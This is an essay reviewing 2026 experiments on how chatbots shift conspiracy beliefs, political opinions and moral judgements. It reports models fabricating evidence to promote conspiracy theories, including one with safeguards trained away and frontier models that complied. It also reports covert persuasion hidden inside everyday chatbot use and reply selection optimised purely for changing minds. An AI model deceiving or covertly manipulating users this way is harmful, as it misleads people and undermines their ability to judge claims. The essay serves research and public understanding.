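The 2024 article left open whether an AI would be as persuasive when it argued for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on that question with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. In both cases, the researchers usually allowed the model to invent evidence.

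This comes close to the opposite-direction test, because the model, the method and the kind of participant are the same and only the conclusion differs. A later fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for something untrue. The study had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

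The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training. It lowered belief in a theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference small enough to be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers told it to. It raised belief by 11.9 points, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant's rating of the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a few exchanges full of made-up evidence.

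In the first experiment, people whom the model had misled also rated its arguments as stronger, more novel and less adversarial than people who heard the case against the conspiracy did. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the conspiracy and 0.37 among those who heard the case against. That difference was small, and only marginal in the second experiment. These better ratings may be partly because people picked theories they already half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them. Even so, people judged the two models about equally unbiased. These results suggest that a user's impression that an adviser is fair and informative is a poor guide to whether it is telling the truth.

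### What favoured the truth

GPT-4o with these instructions does badly on the opposite-direction test when judged by averages alone, but the distribution is more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The averages are similar because the misleading conversations produced more small shifts. Many people came away from those conversations thinking the theory might have some truth to it, while a smaller number abandoned it almost completely after the debunking ones.

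False beliefs were also easy to undo. After the misleading conversation, participants read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and then a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the transcript with them and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants' agreement did not last once they learned of the deception, though it is unclear how much of the fall came from learning of it and how much from the rebuttals. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes from a system that had the full transcript. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get a correction like this.

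In the third experiment, the researchers stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6. The model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The rule also reduced the model's effect when it did promote the theory, to 64 per cent of what the ordinary GPT-4o had achieved.

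The rule did not make promotion harmless, because a model can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. An AI could truthfully tell someone that American military planners once proposed staging attacks as a pretext for invading Cuba, not mention that there is no such evidence for 11 September 2001, and let the listener conclude that those attacks were staged too. Fact-checking each sentence would find no errors. In the second experiment, even the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points. The corresponding figure under the accuracy rule was 5.1 points.

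In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four leading models of the time. They left the developers' normal safeguards in place and explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to argue for the conspiracy.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims among its supporting claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
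| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and in a further 16 per cent of conversations it refused outright. So developers can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but three of the four had not. The three models that complied changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, and the two that made the most false claims were not the most persuasive.

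Participants in this last experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. After a model argued against their theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The misleading conversations increased supportive posting by at most 9 points, which could have been chance. People seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately accept. If that holds outside the laboratory, false beliefs planted by an AI should spread less readily from person to person. They would also be harder to notice, because someone who monitored only public posts would miss much of the change in belief.

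### What being persuaded is worth as evidence

If an adviser could persuade a country to agree to a law whether or not the law was sound, the country's agreement is no evidence for the law. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* applies the same reasoning to a single listener. If false arguments sound as convincing to her as true ones, she can reasonably grant that an argument makes sense and still refuse to change her mind.

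In an invented example, an AI argues for 200 claims, half of them true and half false, to a woman who doesn't know which are which. It persuades her 40 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or not. She ends up believing 40 true claims and 40 false ones, so each claim she believes still has a 50 per cent chance of being true.

Now add an accuracy rule that cuts the AI's success with false claims to 10 per cent and leaves its success with true ones alone. She believes 40 true claims and 10 false ones, so 40 of the 50 are true. In symbols,

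P(true | persuaded) = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

Being persuaded may feel the same to her in both cases, but in the second it should raise her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent.

The rule that Costello and colleagues tested was weaker than this. With the rule, GPT-4o moved people 11.0 points when it argued against the conspiracy and 4.6 when it argued in favour, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 rather than 4 to 1. If we treat average shifts as success rates, which is a crude approximation, the rule would take her from 50 to about 70 per cent. Without the rule, the same approximation gives 52 per cent.

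She can use the higher figure only if she knows that the AI is under the rule, and she can't learn that from the conversation, because a dishonest model can also claim to stick to the facts. The example also assumes that the AI argues for false claims as often as for true ones. If the AI instead picks its own side, and usually picks the better-supported one, its choice of side gives her useful information. An ordinary chatbot with no secret instructions probably behaves more like this when someone asks it about the moon landings.

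### Accuracy rules and value claims

An accuracy rule can still help in a dispute about values, because many value judgements depend partly on facts. Rabb and colleagues also asked their participants how favourably they viewed Jews. Debunking made no difference to the average answer, but among the 266 people who had started out unfavourable, it raised the rating by 7 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group. Some of their hostility apparently depended on false claims. The change may not have lasted, since a simple comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference.

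Facts may change fewer minds when a belief holds a community together. The researcher Kerem Oktar told the science magazine Nautilus that we shouldn't expect people to respond strongly to information if giving up a belief would hurt them socially, and that people can also discount evidence on questions they regard as subjective. Both points apply to many moral and religious values. This is a reason to expect factual arguments to change values less than they change conspiracy beliefs, but AI may still be able to change values by other means.

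The accuracy rule can't be applied to pure value claims. Costello and colleagues fact-checked only the models' verifiable claims and left out normative judgements, which would include "A merciful death is better than a painful month of life." An adviser that told only stories of patients dying in pain would obey the rule as long as the stories were true. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers could call such selection misleading because they knew the conclusion was false. On assisted dying, they would first need agreement on what a fair account has to include, and people on opposite sides disagree about that too.

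The other safeguards have the same problem. A correction works by rebutting fabricated claims, so it can't help when an adviser has fabricated nothing. GPT-5.2's refusals protected people because the side it refused to argue for was nearly always wrong. In the assisted dying debate, a model that would argue for only one side would press its developer's answer on every user. If it argued equally well for both sides, whoever wrote its instructions could choose the answer instead.

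## Political persuasion in experiments and in everyday use

Political opinions fall between conspiracy theories and pure questions of value. Evidence can show roughly how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but how many lost jobs would be too many is a value judgment. An AI that argues about the minimum wage can try to change someone's mind about either question, and it will usually have some true facts to offer for whichever side it takes.

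Two December 2025 studies, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, found that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. A year later, a field experiment found that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks had almost no effect. These results are compatible because the 2025 experiments measured what happens once someone is listening, whereas the later result also depended on how often the subject came up.

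### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked to a model instructed to argue for that position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. They could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the position again, and the researchers compared their average rating with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

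The average effect was 9.4 points. Reading a 200-word message from a model moved participants by 6 to 7 points, about 3 points less than a conversation with the same model.

| What the researchers compared | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o against an older one | +3.5 | 8.6 |
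| Sending the most persuasive of 12 or more possible replies (open models) | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training a model on earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | +0.4 | 8.5 |

The figure for computation comes from a trend line across 17 models, the largest of which took more than 10,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models, because each developer had done its own post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are probably much larger. A hundredfold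 increase in computation would add only 3.2 points on the trend line, slightly less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The researchers also post-trained models specifically to be more persuasive. Their more successful method used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a second model to predict, at each point in a conversation, how much a possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the second model scored highest. This made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method is also a fairly pure case of what Michael Klenk calls manipulation, because the score depended only on the expected change of mind, not on whether a reply was accurate or gave good reasons.

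Personal information made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave models a participant's starting view and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. No version added more than one point, so the extra benefit of knowing about a person beforehand seems to be small. This is compatible with the conspiracy experiments, where replying to each person individually worked better than a fixed list of facts, because a chatbot without a personal profile can still respond to whatever someone says during the conversation.

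### Why more information persuades

Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most successful of the eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model that the researchers simply told to be as persuasive as it could. The other strategies included storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their own experiences). Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction.

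Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims were usually more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, which was also when it was most persuasive, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Choosing among 12 replies increased both the number of claims and persuasion most in the open models. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and for 75 per cent among the commercial models.

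This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't establish that making more claims makes a model more persuasive. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims themselves, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised. In *Just the facts*, one of the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to keep replies short cut the number of claims by about a third without detectably weakening the effect. But at 0.3 points per claim, the expected loss was about 3 points, and comparisons between versions in that experiment were uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the two findings could both be right. It is also possible that the first few good facts produce most of the effect and later ones add little.

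Another experiment instead kept the facts the same and changed only how the chatbot presented them. In one version, it asked reflective questions so that people might convince themselves. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that participants across the board moved about 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing argument.

### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

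Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the information was true. A model with web search rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. Training those models on earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points but did not make them measurably more persuasive.

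The percentages understate the change in what a listener hears. Ten claims at 78 per cent accuracy include about eight true claims and two false ones. Twenty-five claims at 62 per cent include 15 or 16 true ones and nine or ten false ones. The second listener hears about twice as many true claims and between four and five times as many false ones. Someone who checked a few of the claims would probably find that most were right, and might then trust the rest.

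The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. And when two conditions had the same total number of claims, the one with more false claims did not persuade people more. Models that supply a lot of facts seem to run out of ones they can state accurately and start making mistakes.

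If so, an accuracy rule would protect people less in politics than it did with conspiracy theories, because a model can find plenty of accurate studies to argue either for or against a tax on sugary drinks. The rule would still be worth having, since people would be better informed after the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would have an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

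A month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. A shift of nine points would have shrunk to between three and four. That is a substantial effect for nine minutes of conversation, but most of the agreement gained on the day had gone within a month. Persistence alone is not enough to pass the reflection test, since keeping a view for a month does not show that someone has thought it over. She may simply not have thought about it since.

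### Conversations before three elections

The *Nature* study, led by Hause Lin, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested attitudes that are harder to change. Before the 2024 American presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations lasted about six minutes. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

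Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that the chatbot arguing for Trump moved people a little over two points towards him. When the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, the shifts were about ten points. On psychedelic drug policy they were between 10 and 14 points, whereas the magazine puts the effect of video advertisements at about 4.5 points.

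The much smaller effect in the American race probably reflects how much voters already knew. As in the levers study, much of the persuasion came from relevant facts and evidence. Most Americans had formed an opinion of Trump years before, so six minutes of facts added little, while few people have heard a detailed case about psychedelics. If this explanation is right, chatbots will have the most influence on questions that people have not thought about much, including many of the moral questions that new technology raises.

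These conversations do poorly on the opposite-direction test because the same method could move people towards either candidate. The effects in the American race differed by less than two points, but that difference may only reflect how firmly each side's voters held their views.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that the team contacted participants again some weeks later, and AEI describes the effects as durable. A durable effect in this sense can still shrink a good deal, as the one in the levers study did.

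### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to talk about politics before the AI made its case. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when they haven't. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

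Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with only two answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person after the open conversation scored higher than about 64 per cent of people who had not had it. The corresponding figure for the covert chatbot was about 51 per cent, where 50 would mean no effect.

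Firm views on the policy cannot explain the failure, because the open conversation in the third group would then have failed too. Secrecy is also an unlikely explanation, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent makes an AI less persuasive, which suggests that hiding it should help.

The main remaining explanation for the smaller effect of covert argument is the amount of exposure. The average effect on a group is the share of people the argument reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. If a covert argument were as strong as the open conversation, reaching about 9 per cent of the group would produce the observed result, because 0.09 × 0.36 is about 0.03. If it reached everyone, each person would have moved only about a tenth as far as someone in the open conversation. The actual reach could lie anywhere between these two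 cases. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, and when the subject comes up, they may want help with a spreadsheet or a school essay rather than a debate. A few sentences of argument during such a task would contain far fewer facts than nine minutes devoted to the question. Opinion shifts from the early weeks also had time to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

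The true covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations either way. The true effect could then be as high as 0.12, although correcting for people's starting views would probably narrow the range. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

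Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for chatbots that address a subject only when it comes up. But his experiment covered one economic policy, and how people raise a subject with a chatbot depends on the subject. Someone whose father is dying may spend many evenings asking about pain relief, what the law allows and whether it would be wrong to stop treatment. A chatbot with a view on assisted dying would have far more opportunities to persuade her than Kalla's chatbot had with a typical user.

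### The argument that real persuasion is scarce

Karthik Tadepalli and Felix Simon both accept the experimental results but doubt that they matter much outside experiments. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) starts from studies such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to something so persuasive, its effects should be visible by now.

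He looks for them first in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing towards the biggest AI advertisers would have led polls to underestimate the Republicans. Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. In one such campaign, 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more.

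Foreign propaganda has been no more successful. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had the AI write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli attributes the difference from experiments to the fact that participants in experiments volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default, which he calls "easy-mode persuasion".

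Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is the difficult part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of between a quarter and a half would help campaigns but would not transform elections. Another figure suggests that few people want these conversations. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

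People may also trust a model less outside experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people who saw the warning argued back more. In a real campaign, rival politicians would give that warning themselves. But the model kept almost three-quarters of its effect, so this kind of distrust weakens persuasion but doesn't prevent it.

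The evidence about attention is stronger than the evidence from election results. AI-generated advertisements are one-way messages, so their failure is little evidence about conversations. An election result also can't show what would have happened without the advertisements, since a party can lose badly and still have gained a little from its spending. The polling error has the same weakness, because a four-point error with other causes could easily obscure an AI effect of half a point. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using the new texting tools to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

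The response rate is more informative. If a campaign sent such texts to a million voters, about 17,000 would reply. Even if all these conversations worked as well as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, changing the answers of 21 people in every 100, the campaign would gain about 3,600 supporters, or 0.4 per cent of the people it contacted. That could decide a very close local race, but it could not create a national consensus.

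### When people come to the AI

The experiments do seem to measure more than polite survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It also found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so a conversation that shifts people's opinions a lot may not get them to act. The petition result is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the opinion shifts are real, but it doesn't answer Tadepalli, because these people had also already started talking to the AI.

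A better reply is that many people already consult chatbots of their own accord, so nobody has to win their attention. A voter might ask one which candidate would do more about rents, for example. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how American campaigns are learning to influence what chatbots tell voters who ask about candidates. Jordan Haines, the chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, said that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers. He leads a team that built a system to influence them, so he has reason to emphasise its promise, and control over an answer does not guarantee a vote.

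Chatbots may change people's opinions even without instructions to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue with a language model by voice and rated their opinion on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far". Compared with a control group, models that took the "not far enough" position moved opinion about 1 point in that direction, and models that took the "too far" position moved it 0.4 points the other way. Opinions also shifted when the model had no instructions to persuade. A developer could therefore influence what users think about an issue without intending to.

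People may also be less guarded with an AI than with another person. Geoff Tomaino and his colleagues had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more. Few people care deeply about when they exercise, and they might well argue harder about abortion. But if the habit carries over to moral questions, users would give up one of the main ways people test an argument, which is to object and see how the other side responds.

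The UK AI Security Institute's research summary, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), lists uses that have already appeared outside experiments, including recruitment by extremist groups and false identities that helped state-linked workers get jobs at Western companies. The institute adds that these cases don't show how effective the influence was. They do suggest that Tadepalli's evidence covers only part of the subject, which he partly acknowledges by setting aside the case of an AI that controls what a platform recommends. A response rate of 1.7 per cent is too low to change national opinion, but it may be enough for a recruiter who needs only a few people to respond.

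Small effects could also matter if one AI reached nearly everyone. In a country of 40 million voters, the 1 percentage point effect in Kalla's experiment would be 400,000 people. For that to happen, the effect would have to be real, and the country's chatbots would have to push in the same direction without rivals or journalists noticing. Huxiu considers this kind of concentration worth guarding against if people come to use a single AI for search, shopping and political information, but adds that fears about new media have often proved exaggerated.

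This evidence supports the sceptics about unsolicited political messages but is much less informative about advice that people seek out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies expose participants to AI messages without giving them a choice, and don't examine whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. That makes the experiments unrealistic as models of election campaigns. They would be more realistic for a society that deliberately used AI advisers to work out its values, because that plan depends on people talking to the advisers at length and taking them seriously. Both groups in the imaginary country did this several evenings a week for a year.

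### Which part of a political view moves

In a simple model, new beliefs about facts and new values can produce the same shift in support for a policy. Suppose a woman's support for an assisted dying law starts at a neutral 50. For each consideration, she multiplies the effect she expects by the importance she gives that consideration, then adds the result to her support. She expects the law to put a fair amount of pressure on frail patients, which she scores as −3, and to relieve some suffering, which she scores as +2. At first she gives both a weight of 10.

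| | Pressure on patients | Relief of suffering | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | −3 × 10 = −30 | +2 × 10 = +20 | 40 |
| She learns that pressure is rarer | −2 × 10 = −20 | +2 × 10 = +20 | 50 |
| She comes to care more about suffering | −3 × 10 = −30 | +2 × 15 = +30 | 50 |

The second and third rows show the same ten-point shift, but her values changed only in the third. Huxiu criticises the persuasion experiments in general for not separating corrected facts from changed value judgements. Preferences between candidates are even harder to interpret, because a voter may move towards Harris after learning about a tax plan, or after deciding that honesty matters more than taxes.

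The levers study offers some indirect evidence that attitudes shifted mostly because beliefs about facts changed. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, and attitudes shifted more in conditions where people reported learning more. Moral reframing, which appeals to values directly, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But moral reframing usually connects a policy to values the listener already has, so this result doesn't show that those values are hard to change. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that such strategies may work less well for an AI than for a human, perhaps because people see an AI as less empathic.

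Facts can also change what someone cares about, at least for a while. Suppose an adviser gives the woman twenty-five accurate facts about painful deaths and none about pressure from families. The adviser has not said that suffering matters more than protection from pressure, and she may not have changed any belief about how common pressure is. But when she answers the survey a minute later, she has been thinking about suffering, and she gives it more weight. An observer who counted claims would record this as persuasion by information. This shift in weight could also help explain why more than half of the effect in the levers study had disappeared after a month, although people may just have forgotten what they read.

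Researchers could test whether the woman's values changed, or only her factual beliefs, by asking related questions. If she now gives more weight to relieving suffering, she should also become more supportive of heavier sedation for dying patients, even if the adviser never mentioned it. If she has only learned that families seldom apply pressure, her opinion on sedation should barely change. The researchers could then tell her that the figures on family pressure were wrong. Her original shift should mostly disappear if it came from those figures, but remain if it came from a change in her values.

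The same distinction affects how long agreement on a policy would last. An adviser could bring the imaginary country's two groups to support one law by changing only what they believe about its effects. If some of those beliefs are false, as nearly a third of the claims were in the most persuasive conditions, the agreement depends on nobody finding out. Ten years of experience with the law might show that families do pressure frail patients, and the two groups would then be as divided as at the start, because their values had never changed.

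## Chatbots that shift moral judgements

In three experiments from 2026, people answered direct questions about morality, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. In two of the experiments, a chatbot told to push people one way changed their judgements, which still differed from the original ones two weeks later. In the third, chatbots told not to recommend anything still changed what people said was important to them, but the change had faded by the next task. These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can change values, but none clearly shows that it did.

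### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Psychologists had reasons both to expect and to doubt that chatbots would shift people's moral judgements. People often resist moral persuasion because they suspect a hidden motive, and they may suspect a machine less. But moral judgement depends heavily on emotion, which people think machines lack, and people tend to distrust algorithms on moral questions. Most earlier studies only asked people to imagine talking to an AI about morality, or showed them fixed messages. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people hold real conversations with an AI.

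The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged alone whether the act in each of 20 moral dilemmas was appropriate. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with it, in about 49 exchanges each, or two to three per dilemma, and then judged the acts again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 dilemmas alone again.

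### Separating two inclinations

*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a well-known dilemma of this kind. Townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. Someone could smother the baby and save everyone else. If a woman calls this appropriate, her answer alone doesn't show whether she cares a great deal about the number of lives saved or just has a weak objection to killing.

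Older tests put the two principles at opposite ends of one scale. The psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski argued that endorsing one does not mean rejecting the other, as the review *To kill or not to kill* explains. They measured the two separately with process dissociation, which compares situations where two mental processes favour the same response with situations where they favour different ones. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* traces the procedure to research on memory.

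Each dilemma therefore comes in two versions. In the conflict version, smothering the baby saves the townspeople's lives, so it is justified on utilitarian grounds but violates a duty. In the agreement version, it only spares them hard labour, so it is wrong on both principles. Lyu and colleagues used ten dilemmas of each kind.

The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts it. Let *A* be the share of agreement dilemmas in which she rejects the harm, and *C* the share of conflict dilemmas in which she does. Then

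A = U + (1 − U) × D

C = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U = A − C, and rearranging the second gives D = C ÷ (1 − U). Here are three invented people:

| | Rejects harm in agreement dilemmas | Rejects harm in conflict dilemmas | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Tom | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Ruth | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |

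Maria and Tom each accept the harm in half of the conflict dilemmas, so an older test would have given them the same score. Process dissociation shows that both inclinations are stronger in Maria. *D* can't be calculated for someone who always follows consequences, because *U* is then 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person from the first experiment.

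The method can't show whether Ruth holds a firm principle against harming people or just says no to whatever anyone proposes, because the duty-based answer to every dilemma is no.

### What the two chatbots changed

Lyu and colleagues report the inclinations as standardised scores, on which zero is the average for the whole experiment.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
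|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Duty-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and had no clear effect on the other. The gains were almost identical, at 0.83 and 0.84. This is close to the worst possible result on the opposite-direction test, because people's moral inclinations followed whichever principle the researchers gave the chatbot.

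Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in duty-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which understates the decline, since the first gap had shrunk by about two fifths and the second by a quarter.

Everyone in the first experiment talked to a chatbot, so some of the change since the first week could have come from seeing the dilemmas again. The differences between the two groups are still reliable because people were assigned at random. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot had a stronger utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67) and about the same duty-based inclination. The duty-based chatbot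 raised duty-based inclination (*d* = 0.77) and this time also lowered utilitarian inclination by nearly as much.

### From dilemmas to laws

In the second experiment, people then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies and rated each from 1 to 7. The policies included legal assisted dying, freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. Neither chatbot had instructions to discuss policy, although the standard set of dilemmas includes one about torturing a person to stop a bomb.

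By changing people's duty-based inclination, the duty-based chatbot lowered their stated willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. For assisted dying, the estimated effect on agreement was −0.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.49 to −0.01). The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

These figures are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than a difference between two groups' average ratings. The duty-based chatbot raised the duty-based score by 0.63 relative to the control group. The published result implies that people who scored one unit higher rated assisted dying about 0.35 points lower, and multiplying 0.63 by 0.35 gives the 0.22. Random assignment is evidence that the chatbot caused the 0.63 increase, but the 0.35 is a correlation. People with strong duty-based inclinations may also be more religious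 or more cautious, so changing the inclination might not change their view of the law by that much. An indirect effect can also exist when two groups' average ratings are the same, if the chatbot changed something else that moved ratings in the opposite direction.

It is also strange that a single moral shift would count against abortion rights, gun control, the death penalty and legal prostitution. Lyu and colleagues explain this as a preference for inaction, because supporting a new policy feels like doing something that might break a moral rule, while keeping the old one feels safe. But the same results would appear if the chatbot had made people more like Ruth, readier to say no to any proposal. The researchers could separate these explanations by presenting some of the policies as existing laws that the government wants to repeal. If the cause is a general reluctance to change things,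 people in a country that used such a chatbot would tend to agree on keeping its current laws, whatever they were.

The utilitarian chatbot did not change people's policy views. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who give more weight to consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be. Agreement on a value may therefore do little to settle a dispute over, for example, an assisted dying law, if people still disagree about how often families pressure frail patients.

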